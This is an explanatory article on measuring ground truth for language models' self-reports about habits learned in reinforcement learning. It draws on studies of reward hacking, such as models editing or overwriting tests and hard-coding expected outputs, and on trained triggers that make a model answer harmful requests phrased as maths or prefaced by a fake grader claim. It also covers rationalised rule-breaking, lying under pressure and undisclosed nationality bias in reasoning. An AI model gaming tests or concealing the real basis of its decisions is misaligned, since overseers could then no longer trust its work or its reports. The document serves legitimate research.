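# Establishing ground truth for checking self-reports of reinforcement-learned propensities

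## What a self-report is checked against, and why the reward is not enough

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use RL late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to improve it at mathematics, programming and other work that a program, another model or a person can score. RL also leaves the model with habits, some of which the developers did not choose. An easy way to learn about these habits is to ask the model. A chat model will answer a question like "Do you ever write code that only works on the tests?", but researchers need a measurement of what the model does to judge whether the answer is right. This measurement, called the behavioural ground truth, is a rate or a label that researchers derive from the model's outputs.

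A model's tendencies after training have to be measured, even though the developers usually chose the grader and know roughly what it rewards. The reward is a rule for scoring outputs. Inferring the model's tendencies from it would save a lot of work, but that inference fails often enough that it should always be checked.

### How RL changes a language model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, is a convenient example. The algorithm takes a question and samples a group of answers from the current model, 64 of them in that paper. A grader gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

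advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the group has eight answers, two correct (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. A penalty term keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. The algorithm then samples new answers from the updated model. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints.

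In the version of GRPO that scores only the finished answer, every token (word or word fragment) of that answer receives the same advantage. When a correct answer is reinforced, its reasoning, layout, tone and any trick it contains therefore all become more likely. The algorithm compares only the model's own answers and never supplies a better one. If all eight answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, add that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers.

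### Propensities, and three kinds of report about them

A propensity is how often a model does a given thing in a given kind of situation, as opposed to whether it can. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that more capability never hurts on a task, while a propensity can be too weak or too strong for it. One of their test items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), so a model does worse if it is either too cautious or too willing to take risks.

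They also list faults in the usual way of measuring propensities, which is to average over a collection of prompts. The average depends on which situations are in the collection. Many of the prompts are hypothetical ("what would you do if..."), so the answer has no consequences. A low rate may also reflect inability. For example, a model that never tampers with its tests may not know how. A propensity is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of situation, which matters later when a model makes a sweeping statement about itself.

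A self-report is what a model says about its own propensities when asked. People often confuse self-reports with remarks that a model makes while working. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training agents to use a computer terminal, gives an example of such a remark. During a code-breaking task, an RL-trained model wrote in its reasoning that its solution cheated by reading the secret key directly and that it needed to fix this, but it submitted the solution anyway.

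An admission after an action is different again, because the model has finished and then concedes, directly or in its written summary, that it took a shortcut. Agents' accounts of their own runs can include either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. It examined the agents' own prose in 681 runs that two automated judges had both labelled as reward hacking, meaning that the agent got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In 404 of these runs (59.3%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 291, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a success.

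A mention or an admission concerns a single run, so the transcript of that run can confirm or refute it. When a model answers a direct question about itself, the answer concerns how often it does something across many situations, nearly all of them outside the conversation. A model could flag every shortcut as it takes it and still deny taking shortcuts when asked in a new conversation. A good record on one kind of report is therefore no evidence about the others until somebody measures both. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also distinguishes reporting traits that a model learned in training from reporting its current internal state. Self-reports of propensities are reports of learned traits.

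### Where the question came from

Much of the current work goes back to Betley, Bao and colleagues, in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They finetuned GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, where the target answer was always the riskier option. The 500 questions did not include words such as "risk" and "chance". They then asked the models about themselves. When asked for one word to describe its behaviour around risk, the finetuned GPT-4o answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A second model, trained on the same questions with the answers flipped, said "cautious" every time. GPT-4o without finetuning mostly gave "balanced" or "cautious".

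A harder test used a game called Make Me Say, in which one player steers another into saying a secret codeword. The codeword never appeared in the training dialogues, yet the finetuned models identified it with accuracy above 0.9. A 2025 follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that a rank-1 adapter, a very small trainable addition to a model's weights, is enough to produce such self-descriptions.

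There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The risk-seeking models also described other people ("my friend Lucy") as somewhat risk-seeking, until the researchers added training examples in which other people made ordinary choices. Part of the effect was therefore a change in how the model described anyone. Finetuning may also push a model towards a risk-taking character, and such characters call themselves bold in ordinary text, so the model would not need to know anything about itself. The codeword result is harder to explain this way. Models trained to behave differently when a trigger appeared in the prompt could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on a trigger, but could not name it. *Introspection Adapters* calls the ability unreliable in models that have not been trained for it.

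These reports were easy to score, though, because the researchers had supplied every target output. They knew what the examples demonstrated, and by flipping the labels they could produce a model for which the opposite report was correct. In RL, the model generates its own outputs, and the designers know only how the grader scored them. They can log which samples scored well, but they cannot tell from the log which feature of those samples the model will carry over to a new situation.

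### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known demonstration of the gap, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents became good at reaching it.

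The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still steered competently past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also computed how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would hit it. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence that the agent pursues coins. *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

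Even "go right" had to be tested, because "go to the wall" fitted the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the agent's internal estimate of reward did not predict where it went either.

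The problem was easy to fix once it was known. When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level generalized to coins placed anywhere.

If a CoinRun agent could talk and truthfully said "I go right", anyone using the reward function as the answer key would mark the report false and would mark "I go for the coin" correct. Further testing on the training levels would not expose the mistake, because both descriptions predict the same behavior there.

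### Why the reward underdetermines the habit

Language models show the same ambiguity, at least in constructed cases. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first finetuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt carries label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse on the same questions. They then ran RL on label A only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model became Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the reward did not cover refusing under label B. The setup is deliberately artificial, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

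The paper also analyzes mathematically what happens when two policies earn the same reward. Treat a model as a fixed set of policies, where policy *i* is used with probability *wᵢ* and earns average reward *rᵢ*, and let *R* be the average reward of the whole mixture. If the probabilities come from adjustable scores through a softmax (the usual way of turning scores into probabilities), gradient ascent changes the score of policy *i* at the rate *wᵢ(rᵢ − R)*. If policies *i* and *j* both earn the maximum reward *r\**, the logarithm of their ratio *wᵢ/wⱼ* changes at the rate *(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − R)*, which is positive whenever *wᵢ* is larger than *wⱼ* and the mixture still contains a policy that earns less than *r\**. Training therefore increases the ratio in favor of whichever policy was more common at the start, even though both earn the same reward. This is only a sketch, because training a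 real network also changes the policies themselves, but it indicates that the information missing from the reward is in the model before training.

Whether training finds a rewarded behaviour also depends on the starting model. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of truly correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it was the opening word "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The damage tracked how often the model produced the feature before training, multiplied by the feature's advantage. In other experiments in the survey, the model never learned an available hack in some runs. So a developer can know that the grader has a flaw without knowing whether the model exploits it.

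Training can also change things that no one rewarded. The clearest evidence comes from training with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language model, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written those answers, its arithmetic accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points, while the earlier checkpoint's rose by 2.9.

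Training can also make a model lose knowledge as a side effect. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), GRPO taught a model to keep five banned ingredients out of its recipes, and the model's retained third-person knowledge fell from 93% to 14%.

The most recent reward also does not describe everything a model retains from training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach one object and then retrained many of them to reach another. Preferences for features of the first object persisted after the second stage, even where that stage did not reward them. These are toy agents in small mazes, but language models also go through several stages of training, and it would be surprising if the last stage erased all the effects of the earlier ones.

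### What a report can claim

If a coding model's self-report is "I special-case the tests", meaning that it writes code to pass the particular tests it can see, the claim is about present behaviour. To check it, researchers sample the model many times on coding tasks and count how often it does this. They have to specify which tasks, and the report has to give something like a rate, because "I sometimes do this" is true whether the model does it 1% or 90% of the time.

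Checking the self-report "I do this more than before" requires counting the behavior in both the current model and an earlier checkpoint, with the same prompts and counting method. A high rate in the current model alone cannot support the claim, since the model may have had the habit before RL began.

"Training made me do this" is a causal claim, and a difference between two checkpoints does not show which part of the training was responsible. Researchers need a second run that differs only in the suspected cause, such as one with the same tasks but a grader that does not reward special-casing. The random-reward results show that a habit that grows during RL might also have grown under a meaningless reward.

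"I do this because it is rewarded" can mean two things, which need different evidence. It may mean that the habit became common because the grader rewarded it, which can be checked with the comparison run. Or it may mean that the model is aiming for reward now, in which case changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change what it does. The CoinRun agent fits the first meaning but not the second. It learned to run right because that was rewarded, and it kept running right after the coin had moved.

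## Comparing the trained model with earlier checkpoints

To check the claim "I do this more than before", researchers choose a set of prompts, fix the sampling settings and the grader, and run the same test on the checkpoint from before RL and on the one from after it. The change in the propensity is

*d* = rate after − rate before

Sampling settings can affect how often a model shows a behavior. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that the models could cheat on. One trained model cheated on 96.3% of puzzles at temperature 0, where it always picks its most probable next token, and on 85.0% at temperature 1, where it samples more freely. Measuring two checkpoints at different temperatures could therefore create or hide a difference of about 11 percentage points.

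### How large a difference has to be

With one answer per prompt, a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the two checkpoints answered different prompts, the standard error of *d* would be √(SE_before² + SE_after²). But they answer the same prompts, and a prompt that tempts one checkpoint usually tempts the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference on each prompt and computes the standard error from those differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows where the gain comes from:

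variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The more the checkpoints agree about which prompts are tempting, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error.

In an invented example, the earlier checkpoint hacks on 20 of 200 prompts (10%) and the later one on 32 (16%), so *d* is 6 points. Without pairing, the standard error is about 3.3 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, which includes zero. In this example, both checkpoints hack on 16 of the prompts, only the earlier one on 4, and only the later one on 16. The paired standard error is therefore about 2.2 points, and the interval runs from 1.7 to 10.3, which excludes zero. The 20 prompts where the checkpoints disagree support the same conclusion. If training had changed nothing, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time.

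Sampling each of 200 prompts ten times gives a better estimate for each prompt, but it is not equivalent to testing 2,000 prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, accounts for this by resampling whole prompts together with all their answers. It also calculates how many prompts a comparison needs. Detecting the hypothetical rise from 10% to 16% with 80% probability takes about 490 prompts without pairing and about 210 with it, by the usual approximation.

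### Separating the reward from the rest of the training

A clear difference still does not show that the reward caused it, as experiments with random rewards illustrate most clearly. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test when trained with random rewards and 29.1 when trained with correct ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the same model family also improved when the rewards depended only on formatting or favoured wrong answers.

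Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each update in the training algorithm, amplified habits the model already had. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent gain. Mao and colleagues, whose two checkpoints gained very different amounts from the same random rewards, add that the prompt matters. These results concern ability, but a before-and-after comparison of habits is vulnerable to the same problem.

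The remedy is a control run, which keeps the starting checkpoint, prompts, settings and number of steps but gives no reward for the behaviour in question. The effect of the reward is then a difference between two differences:

effect = (rewarded run − before) − (control run − before)

Because the trained and control runs start from the same checkpoint, the baseline measurement cancels when one run's change is subtracted from the other's. The effect is therefore the gap between the two final checkpoints, and its standard error should leave out the error in the baseline. Researchers still need the baseline to know whether the habit grew in the trained run, because a decline in the control run could produce the same gap.

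Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran controls of this kind. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with another language model judging its answers against a list of criteria (a rubric). In some runs, a second judge added a bonus whenever an answer contained an irrelevant feature, such as a phrase of blessing. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 43.2 after training with the blessing bonus. The bonus seems to have lowered the score by about 4 points, an effect that comparing only the scores before and after training with the bonus would miss. However, one run per condition is not enough to confirm a difference of that size.

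### Reward hacking in gpt-oss-20b

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared checkpoints of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. They first trained copies of it to follow a "constitution" of five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. One version of the constitution stated only the rules, one said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The training used invented documents about the model, then example answers, then RL with a judge that rewarded following the constitution. The researchers then applied RL that rewarded breaking a rule.

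One form of this RL ran for 50 steps in coding environments where cheating could earn reward. The researchers measured the result with ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass them only by cheating. On the Impossible-LiveCodeBench part, the hack rate of the original gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38%, averaged over three training runs. The benchmark had about 200 usable tasks, so sampling error is only a few points, too small to explain the rise. If this model reported that it cheats on such tests more than before, it would be correct.

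There was no control run for gpt-oss-20b itself to test whether the reward caused the increase. Khursheed and colleagues did run controls for two of the character-trained models, those with the assigned rules and the America-based rules. They trained each for 50 steps on SWE-smith, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and restored the tests before grading so that editing them earned nothing. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the assigned-rules model hacked 0.5% of the time after this ordinary coding RL and 52% after the reward-hacking RL. For the America-based model, the figures were 6.4% and 13%, a much weaker contrast given that the 6.4% comes from one run.

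The measured effect of RL on hacking also depends on the test. Ordinary coding RL reduced hacking below its starting rate in both models on Impossible-SWEbench, which uses larger software projects, but it raised the assigned-rules model's rate from 23% to 30% on School of Reward Hacks. The latter test contains 1,073 single-turn tasks whose prompts reveal a crude grading rule, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful".

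The appendix gives two reasons not to subtract those 7 points from any rise that followed the reward-hacking RL. First, the reward-hacking runs used different tasks from the control, including synthetic programming problems, olympiad problems and rewriting a library's class, so the runs differed in more than whether cheating was rewarded. Second, the researchers ran the control only once per model. The 7 points could therefore come from coding RL in general, from SWE-smith in particular or from something peculiar to that one run. Still, a rise of this size on School of Reward Hacks is weak evidence that rewarding cheating had an effect, because the control produced one without rewarding it.

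Other habits also changed in the control runs. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. The assigned-rules model's lie rate on MASK's factual questions rose from 18.6% to 29.4% after reward-hacking RL and to 25.2% after ordinary coding RL. The America-based model's rate rose from 18.2% to 20.0% after reward-hacking RL and to 22.7% after ordinary coding RL. Both models had preferred American companies almost every time, but that preference dropped to 59.5% and 77.0% after ordinary coding RL. A self-report attributing these changes to rewarded cheating would be partly or wholly wrong about the cause.

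A better-matched comparison in the same study left the coding tasks unchanged and added 125 short requests to each step. Some runs used requests graded by the constitution judge, and others used ordinary chat requests graded for helpfulness. On School of Reward Hacks, the two models hacked 26% and 24% of the time after training with the constitution requests, while both hacked 37% of the time after training with the chat requests. On ImpossibleBench, the constitution requests did not reduce hacking. These results support the claim "practising the rules made me cheat less" for written tasks with a visible scoring rule, but not for coding agents.

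### A habit that appears only with a trigger

In the second form of rule-breaking RL, the reward depended on how a request was worded. The researchers had another model rewrite harmful requests as mathematics problems, with variables, constraints and an objective. Training rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering the rewritten version and penalized it for answering the plain one. On 313 held-out requests, the share that received a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps for the rewritten versions and barely changed for the plain ones.

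A before-and-after comparison that used only plain requests would have shown that the model still refuses them, which would have seemed to confirm its self-report "I refuse harmful requests". But that self-report is false for harmful requests phrased as mathematics. The habit of complying with those requests spread partly to requests rewritten as programming tasks, and very little to requests recast as scenes from a story.

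As a closer control, the researchers trained the assigned-rules and America-based models with harmless requests in place of the rewritten harmful ones and kept everything else the same. The rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests rose only to about 8%, which was gpt-oss-20b's rate before any of this training. With the harmful requests included, the character-trained models reached about 60% after the same 60 steps, so most of the increase came from training on those requests.

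The character-trained models learned more slowly than the original, which reached 82% by then. A model that attributed this delay to its rule against harm would be giving a plausible but unsupported account, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 58.7%, within the range of those that had it. After 120 steps, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. So a model can break a rule often while treating it as intact in its reasoning, and it may then answer "do you follow your rules?" differently from "do you answer requests like this one?" These results varied little between versions of the constitution.

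### Rewarded flaws that models did not learn

In Countdown-Code, the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target number. It returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it, and can edit both. Training rewards the model when the test passes. The researchers check the arithmetic separately and count a hack when the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL, giving each the same editable test and the same reward for passing it. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the arithmetic. Inferring from the reward alone that a model had learned to cheat would therefore have been wrong for six of the eight.

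Wang and colleagues' experiments show the same thing within one model. They gave Qwen3-4B a reward bonus for one of four features (particular words, blessings, praise of its own answer, or a fixed format) on either instruction-following or medical tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to add blessings on the instruction-following tasks or use the fixed format on the medical ones, though it learned each in the other setting. The model was able to produce blessings, since it did so in 98.67% of trials when asked. The researchers suggest that the features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover them during training. In the six runs that led to hacking, the model picked up a feature earlier when that feature tended to appear in good answers at the start, but six runs are limited evidence for a general rule.

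### Whether RL installed the tendency or amplified it

Khalifa and colleagues also added a supervised stage before RL. They collected about 15,600 puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution whose test passed, and finetuned the models to imitate them. About 1.2% of the solutions were hacks. After this stage, the models' hacking rate was still close to zero. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack from RL alone, hacked on over 96% of puzzles.

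The supervised examples seem to have given this model a tendency to hack that was too rare to notice until RL amplified it. Comparing only the checkpoints before and after RL would instead suggest that RL installed the habit. But when the researchers removed the hacks from the supervised data and repeated the same RL, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The form of cheating also suggests that the habit came from the supervised examples. The model overwrote the test so that it always passed, as o4-mini did in some of its hacks, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from RL alone, changed the target number. Supervised training on hacks followed by RL did not always produce frequent hacking, since Llama-3.1-8B went through both stages and hardly ever hacked.

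A near-zero starting rate is thus poor evidence that a tendency was absent. If a model hacks on none of 200 prompts, its true rate could be as high as 1.5% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*). Training draws far more samples than a test does. With 4,000 puzzles and 8 attempts at each, a habit that appears once in 1,000 attempts would appear about 32 times in a single pass, and GRPO could reinforce it each time.

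The harmful answers to mathematical requests are an easier case, because gpt-oss-20b already gave them 8% of the time and RL amplified them. Khursheed and colleagues also tried a different trigger, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without this paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests with the paragraph and under 1% without it. This is the strongest candidate here for a tendency that RL created. However, the initial zero counts only answers that a judge rated seriously harmful, so RL may have amplified milder compliance that was already present.

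Khalifa and colleagues also measured how far cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after both stages. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after the supervised stage to 17% after RL. These rates count only solutions that pass the visible tests, and training changes which solutions pass, so that change could account for part of the increase. Cheating on HumanEval usually meant hard-coding the expected outputs, which the puzzles had not taught and which a self-report about editing test files would not cover.

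### Which "before", how many runs, and what lies between

OpenAI had already used RL on gpt-oss-20b before releasing it, so the 3% hack rate is a baseline only for the 50 steps that Khursheed and colleagues added. It cannot show what the earlier RL did. To check a model's claim that its last round of training changed it, researchers need the checkpoint from just before that round. If the model claims that RL gave it a habit, they need a checkpoint from before any RL, which outsiders often cannot get. An early checkpoint may also have a low hack rate only because it cannot yet follow instructions or write code well enough to hack.

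The choice of baseline checkpoint can change the conclusion. In the character-trained models, lying on MASK fell after the supervised stages and returned almost to its original level after the constitution RL. The constitution RL therefore increased lying relative to the supervised checkpoint, but character training as a whole changed it little relative to the original gpt-oss-20b. A self-report such as "training made me more honest" has to specify which training it means.

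Repeating the training matters because RL is random, and a standard error calculated over prompts doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. After two runs of the same reward-hacking RL on the assigned-rules model, one resulting model chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions and the other chose it 46.4% of the time, so the average of about 73% is far from both results. To learn what a training recipe does, researchers should treat each run as one observation. With three runs, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 4.30 × *s*/√3, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. Researchers can't estimate *s* from a single control run. To score a self-report, however, they should use the behaviour of the model that gave it.

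Checkpoints from the middle of training show changes that can't be seen by comparing only the first and last. With the paragraph about the grader, gpt-oss-20b temporarily answered up to a third of harmful requests even without the trigger. The character-trained models learned more slowly but had nearly caught up by step 120, when they gave harmful answers to 85–91% of the rewritten requests, compared with 92% for the original. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the onset of hacking ranged from step 68 to step 478, so if training had stopped at step 400, self-praise would have been counted among the habits that never took hold. They define the onset as the first step at which the bonus has made the total reward diverge from the quality score and the feature has become common in high-scoring answers. In one trial, an automated detector that mostly compared the first and last checkpoints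 placed the onset at step 631, although it occurred at about step 116.

Each added checkpoint also makes it more likely that some difference will appear by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to several models, with one test of whether any of them differ. Researchers who then compare individual pairs can apply Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* applies it to every pair, including those nobody planned to report.

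## Changing one feature of the environment

Comparing checkpoints can show that a model rejects more loan applications than it used to, but not whether it is reacting to the applicants' debts, their nationality or the wording of the form. To find out, researchers write two versions of a situation that differ in one feature and run the same model on both. They call the edited version a counterfactual environment. If changing only feature *F* changes the behaviour, the behaviour depends on *F*, and a self-report that denies this is false.

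### Matched pairs

Each of *n* prompts comes in two versions, one with *F* and one without, and the estimate is a difference in rates:

effect of *F* = rate with *F* − rate without *F*

Suppose the model makes one yes-or-no decision per version. Pairs with the same decision in both versions add nothing to the difference. If *b* of the *n* pairs get a yes only with *F*, and *c* only without it, the effect is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would explain, the same comparison made for the 16-to-4 split in the invented checkpoint example.

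Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this design to look for influences that models do not give as reasons. In one experiment, they varied a sentence about the applicant's religion in loan applications and left the finances alone. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a million times. In one pair with identical debt-to-income ratios, the model treated the ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one version, but as outweighed by good credit when it approved the other.

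Everything except *F* has to stay fixed, including the checkpoint, the sampling settings, the grader and the rest of the prompt. Even then, a model sampled at a nonzero temperature will sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so one flipped pair is weak evidence that *F* matters. Random flips should go in both directions about equally often, so the test compares *b* with *c* instead of counting flips. But real effects can cancel too. If a feature helps some applicants and hurts others, *b* and *c* may be equal even though the model always uses the feature. Sampling each version many times and comparing the results prompt by prompt would reveal this.

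An effect of zero is also weaker evidence than a large effect. If an application gives both a nationality and a passport number, and either is enough to trigger a rejection, deleting only one changes nothing. A matched pair tests only the checkpoint that answered it, so showing that RL caused the dependence also requires a comparison with the earlier checkpoint.

### A model that learned to approve Canadians

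Arditi and colleagues deliberately created such a dependence in *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), which they describe as preliminary research. They generated descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan, drawing each applicant's age, gender, education, occupation and nationality at random. Incomes were between $50,000 and $65,000, and expenses were close to income, so most applicants had a small surplus or deficit. The correct answer was "approve" for every Canadian and "reject" for every American.

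The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a medium-sized chat model. Its instructions described it as a loan officer who should weigh all relevant information and judge whether the applicant would repay. They did not mention the nationality rule. The model had to write its reasoning before its recommendation. During GRPO training, it received up to 2 points for the correct recommendation and up to 1 point for using the required format and giving a valid answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

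The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. At temperature 0, its recommendations for 2,000 new applicants followed the rule about 99.5% of the time. Because the researchers assigned nationality at random, this figure is nearly a matched-pair estimate. With equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, it implies an approval rate about 99 percentage points higher for Canadians.

They also built one pair of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's nationality. Both described a 65-year-old male administrator with a bachelor's degree who earned $63,265 and spent $64,355. The model approved the loan when he was Canadian, describing his $1,090 deficit as too small to be a major concern. It rejected him when he was American, describing the same deficit as financial strain and adding that he might be close to retirement.

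This is very good ground truth for a self-report. If someone asked the model whether nationality affects its loan decisions, the right answer would be that nationality almost completely determines them, at least for applicants like these. The data did not include a Canadian with no income, so the evidence would not support a report of "I approve every Canadian."

### Mentioning a feature and giving it as a reason

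Arditi and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each response and judge whether it mentioned the applicant's nationality and whether, going by the text, the recommendation depended on nationality.

The two criteria give opposite answers. If any mention counts as disclosure, the model disclosed nationality in 43.9% of responses, the share that contained the word "Canadian" or "American". But these mentions were mostly in an opening recap of the application, and the rate before RL was 42.8%, so training had hardly changed it despite completely changing the decisions. The researchers report that the model never stated that nationality was a factor, so by the second criterion it disclosed nothing.

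Other rules gave similar results, though the researchers consider them less certain. When the rule concerned gender, the share of responses that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to about 98%, but the model rarely used gender to justify a decision. The exception was a rule to approve applicants with a positive net income, which the model often cited. Loan officers would be expected to follow this rule anyway, so the model's ordinary explanations happened to fit it.

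The second criterion can also be too generous. One version of the training rewarded approving applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. The trained model discussed net income in many responses, and the judge counted this as using net income, but the model described small surpluses as dangerously thin and small deficits as negligible. Anyone reading a single response would learn that net income mattered but get the direction of its effect wrong. They would have to compare responses across applicants to see the rule.

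Studies also differ on how to classify a response that dismisses a feature as irrelevant, such as "nationality is not a factor here." Arditi and colleagues' judge would classify this response as not using nationality, so it would count as silence. Arcuschin and colleagues would count it as disclosure, because the reader at least learns that the model considered the feature. Neither rule is ideal for checking self-reports, because the response makes a claim about influence that the matched pairs show to be false.

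These findings concern the reasoning the model wrote while deciding. The researchers did not ask the trained model in a fresh conversation whether nationality influences its decisions, so the experiment does not show how it would answer. One reader of the post concluded that models don't know what they learn. Someone replied by citing *Tell Me About Yourself*, in which finetuned models described some of their learned habits. It is still unclear whether a model trained like this one could do the same.

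### Freezing the reasoning

The model's decision could depend on nationality in two ways. The model might read "American" and reject the application directly, regardless of its reasoning. Or nationality might first bias the reasoning, which then leads to the rejection.

To test whether nationality affected the model's recommendations directly or through its reasoning, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning did not mention nationality. They flipped the nationality in the prompt, kept the original reasoning word for word and had the model produce only a new recommendation. No recommendation would change if nationality acted only through the reasoning, and nearly all would change if it acted only directly. About 85% stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that most of the effect came through the reasoning.

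The researchers later tried two variations in response to comments on the post. When the model could add to the frozen reasoning before answering, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. In one case it added that the applicant's income was relatively high, then approved the loan it had been about to reject. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue, only about 37% stayed the same. With no reasoning kept, the figure should be close to zero, because the model would write new reasoning to suit the new nationality. So even the first half of the text, around 150 tokens, had considerable influence.

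*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a general protocol based on partial reasoning. It reveals a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question bit by bit and measures how the probability of each answer changes.

Several readers questioned how to interpret the 85% figure. One argued that the model has in effect decided before it writes anything, and that the reasoning is an excuse for the decision. During training, the reasoning and the nationality always agreed, so the model could get the answer equally well from either. On this view, the model relies on the reasoning only because training was short and the task narrow. It should come to rely on the nationality alone if it is trained for longer, or on examples in which reasoning and nationality conflict. A second reader noted that the reasoning often ends with a phrase such as "likely to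 repay the loan on time", which reveals the recommendation. Freezing text like that would preserve the answer almost automatically, so 85% might even be low.

The researchers accepted the first reader's description. They replied that they had wanted to know how models naturally learn in this setting, and that this model seemed to use its reasoning as a reliable store for the decision, though it could have learned to ignore the reasoning. The reader answered that nobody should assume the same of larger models or more realistic tasks. The two sides still disagree about how far the finding extends beyond this checkpoint, and nobody in the exchange ran the longer training that would decide it.

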